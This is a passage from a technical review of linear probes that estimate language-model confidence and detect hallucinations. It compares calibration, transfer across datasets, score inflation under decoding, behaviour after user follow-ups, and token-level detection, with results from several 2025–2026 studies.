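The method in the last row of the table relies on different models tending to make different confident mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer, trained another probe on that model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. Even a small second model helped. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions, the model's own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors, and adding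 a probe on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.845. When the second model had 72 billion parameters, the best weight for the original model's probe was zero.

### What the two sides can agree on

Xi and colleagues compared their probe with stated confidence on two models and four sets of factual questions, and the probe had the better ECE, AUROC and Brier score in all 24 comparisons. But it missed confident misconceptions. On MMLU, they asked each multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in every order, the probe's average score was still 0.67. That is probably lower than its average over all answers, since models finetuned on its scores got 84% of these questions right. So the probe does seem to give such errors lower scores, but not nearly low enough.

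These findings are compatible. Many errors on factual questions are guesses, so a probe that detects guessing will rank answers well overall. Both sides could accept that a low score is good evidence of a guess, while a high score mostly shows that the model has a strong association, which may be false. The simplest way to measure how much this matters in an application is to ask the model again each question it got wrong, and report the AUROC separately for the errors it repeats.

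This also gives more reason to suspect that CoDec's gains on TruthfulQA come partly from a learned preference for denials. Many of the errors there are popular myths, which are probably associated hallucinations, and activations seem to contain only a weak signal about those. Testing a probe trained on other questions would help settle this, because that probe couldn't have learned TruthfulQA's patterns.

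A similar problem arises when models reason at length. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* classifies wrong solutions to maths problems by restarting the model from successive points in each one. In a near miss, some restarts still reach the right answer, however late they begin. In other solutions, a single step ruins the attempt, and at most one in ten restarts after it succeeds. With a cut-off of 0.5, a calibrated probe on Qwen3 8B missed 47% of the near misses and 81% of the ruined solutions. The higher miss rate for ruined solutions comes at least partly from how the probe was trained, because another probe that read the same layers, but used different labels and a different training procedure, tended to score ruined solutions lower than near misses. It is also plausible that the model reasons smoothly from its mistake, so nothing later looks uncertain.

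### New questions and new tasks

On unfamiliar data, a probe can lose its ranking, its scale or both. Xi and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and then used it unchanged on other questions:

| Question set | Model's accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (training) | 72.9% | 0.015 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.014 | 0.913 |
| Natural Questions | 44.0% | 0.078 | 0.826 |
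| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.075 | 0.705 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 0.398 | 0.864 |

On SimpleQA, the probe became much worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, although its ECE stayed fairly low. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, it still ranked answers well, but its scores were far too low. Since 94.4% of the answers were right, nearly all of the ECE of 0.398 must come from underconfidence, so the average score was about 0.944 − 0.398 ≈ 0.55. A cut-off of 0.6 chosen on trivia questions would therefore withhold a large share of the correct maths answers.

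The difference in accuracy between the two sets can't be the main reason for the loss of scale, although Xi and colleagues attribute the loss to it. If right and wrong maths answers had produced the same scores as right and wrong trivia answers, respectively, the larger share of right maths answers would have raised the average above TriviaQA's, which was about 0.73, but the average was lower. The activations of correct maths answers must therefore lie in a different place along the probe's direction from those of correct trivia answers.

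Platt scaling on some labelled maths answers would correct most of the error in scale, but a loss of ranking requires new training data or a different signal. ECE alone doesn't show which failure has occurred. Anyone moving a probe to a new task can find out by labelling a sample of answers there, checking the AUROC, and comparing the average score with the accuracy.

Probes also transfer less well between datasets on confident errors. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on SciQ and tested it on TriviaQA, or the reverse, its average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.89 on errors that varied between samples, but from 0.81 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, which the model repeated across samples.

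### Picking the highest score inflates it

Suppose that CoDec compares seven candidate tokens, each of which would lead to a right answer with probability 0.5. The probe's scores contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Any single score is right on average, but the highest of the seven is not:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s_1,\dots,s_7)\big] = 0.5 + 1.35 \times 0.1 \approx 0.64.$$

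The factor 1.35 is the expected maximum of seven draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest-scoring candidate has an average confidence of 0.64 but is right only half the time. With 32 candidates, as in Xi and colleagues' reranking test, the factor is 2.07 and the average confidence would be 0.71.

Averaging over a long answer doesn't remove this inflation. With greedy decoding, errors in the token scores partly cancel out, and the average error over ten tokens has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. But if a decoder picks each token for its high score, each token's error tends to be positive, and the average score stays about 0.14 too high.

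The real effect in CoDec is probably smaller. CoDec also considers each token's probability, so it doesn't always pick the candidate with the highest confidence. Some errors are shared by all seven candidates, for example when the probe misjudges the question. These don't affect the choice or add to the inflation. If the correlation between the candidates' errors is 0.75, the inflation is half as large as it would be if the errors were independent.

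Good calibration across questions doesn't prevent this. A score of 0.64 can be correct on average over all questions but too high for the winner on questions where the candidates are equally good. Xi and colleagues finetuned a model to state the probe's score, and its ECE on TriviaQA was only 0.024. Yet its confidence in mutually exclusive answers to the same question added up to 1.38 on average, though at most one of them can be right. For the original model, the total was 2.29.

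Liu and colleagues measured ActCab's calibration on sampled answers, which no probe had helped to choose. Their results therefore don't show that an answer CoDec gives with a confidence of 0.8 is right 80% of the time. Testing this would require labeling a few hundred of CoDec's final answers as right or wrong and comparing their accuracy with their confidence scores. The same labels could be used to fit a correction to the scores. Scoring the finished answer with a different probe would also help, as long as the two probes don't make the same mistakes.

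### After the user replies

Researchers usually train and test probes on a single question and answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, also tested them on a second turn of conversation. The probe takes the same input as ActCab, the average last-layer activation over the answer's tokens. Tran trained it on first answers, then applied it without retraining after the user had agreed with the model's answer, asked the model to repeat it, or suggested a right or wrong alternative.

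When Qwen2.5 7B was tested on 200 TriviaQA questions, asking again almost never changed a wrong answer, but it raised the probe's score for the answers that stayed wrong by an average of 0.38. P(True) rose by only 0.01 for the same answers. The probe's score also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. Tran concludes that the score rises for the answer the model keeps, whether or not that answer is true.

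This conclusion holds for fewer models than the main analysis suggested. In that analysis, the score for persistent errors rose in all 24 combinations of model and question set, but Tran had trained the probes on the same questions. A probe that has memorized its training answers gives the wrong ones scores near 0, so almost any change in the activations will raise those scores. When Tran repeated the analysis on held-out questions, the score still rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5 7B after the user asked again, and by 0.20 for Llama 3 8B, but it did not rise reliably for four other models.

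Tran also tested what happens when the user calls an answer wrong and suggests a plausible false one. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. The next table shows the scores' quality before and after, with the probe tested on held-out questions:

| Score | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.118 | 0.260 | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
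| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |

The probe loses both calibration and ranking, while P(True) keeps its ranking. The probe's score and the answer's likelihood both rise when the user asks again, but for answers that stayed wrong, the two changes were only weakly related. This suggests that the probe's score doesn't rise simply because a repeated answer is easier to predict.

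Before relying on a probe in a chatbot, developers should therefore test it on held-out questions in conversations that include follow-up messages. Letting the model abstain is a poor substitute. When Tran offered Qwen2.5 7B that option, it abstained on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed correct.

Sarfati and colleagues found a related effect in forecasting when they removed news articles from the prompt and measured how much the model's forecast, its written reasoning and the probe's score changed. The change in the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the probe's score, but only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning. This makes the probe useful for detecting which evidence influenced a forecast, but it also suggests that misleading evidence could move the probe's score along with the forecast.

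### Long answers

A single confidence score is hard to interpret when an answer makes many claims. If an answer contains 20 independent claims and each is right with probability 0.95, the chance that all are right is about 36%. A score of 0.36 would be well calibrated for the whole answer, but a reader would not know which claim to check.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, give each response only one score, for whether it contains anything that the retrieved passages don't support. A separate model, the observer, reads the passages, the question and the finished response. A linear probe then scores the observer's average middle-layer activation over the response's tokens. Because the observer needs only text, the method also works for closed models. The method doesn't test whether a claim is true, since the passage that supports it can be wrong.

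The probe was trained on 15,090 human-annotated responses from six models in the RAGTruth dataset. On 2,700 test responses, its AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the observer model. Asking the same observer models whether the response contained an unsupported claim gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728. A detector that marks unsupported passages from the text alone reached 0.864, and averaging its score with the probe's raised this to 0.924.

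The probe does less well when unsupported claims are rare. About 35% of the test responses contained one, but for two of the six models the rate was near 10%. For those two, the F1 score at a cut-off of 0.5 was only about 0.40, compared with at most 0.76 overall. F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of errors found. Rathmayr and colleagues had weighted the training data so that responses with and without unsupported claims counted equally. If responses otherwise look the same, a score of 0.5 then corresponds to about a 10% risk for these two models, so a cut-off of 0.5 produces many false alarms. Loading the observer at a different numerical precision than in training also lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

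Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token where a hallucination starts, which guided decoding also has to do to avoid the hallucination. Their classifiers label every token as factual, as the start of a hallucination or as its continuation. On text from three small models, F1 scores for starting tokens ranged from 0.11 to 0.35. A simple network that uses one token's activations at a time did about as well as more complex classifiers that process the whole sequence.

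For SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this simple network detected 39% of the 265 starting tokens, or about 103, and raised roughly 220 false alarms. Its AUROC on the same task was 0.90, but only 2.4% of the tokens start a hallucination, so even a small error rate on the rest produces more false alarms than correct warnings. The area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for this rarity, was only 0.33. An attention-based detector that Ogasa and Arase proposed in 2025 did slightly better, with 0.37.

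Continuation tokens seem easier to detect, with an F1 score of up to 0.80 for TinyLlama, another small model. But 57% of the tokens in that test set continue a hallucination, so labelling every token as a continuation would score 0.73. Gupta and Buscaldi also report that a second model reading the text can match or beat the generating model at finding where its hallucinations start, even when the second model is smaller.

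Locating the decisive mistake in a chain of reasoning is also difficult. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to predict which step ruined a solution. In ten runs, it never beat a rule that picks a late step based only on the solution's length.
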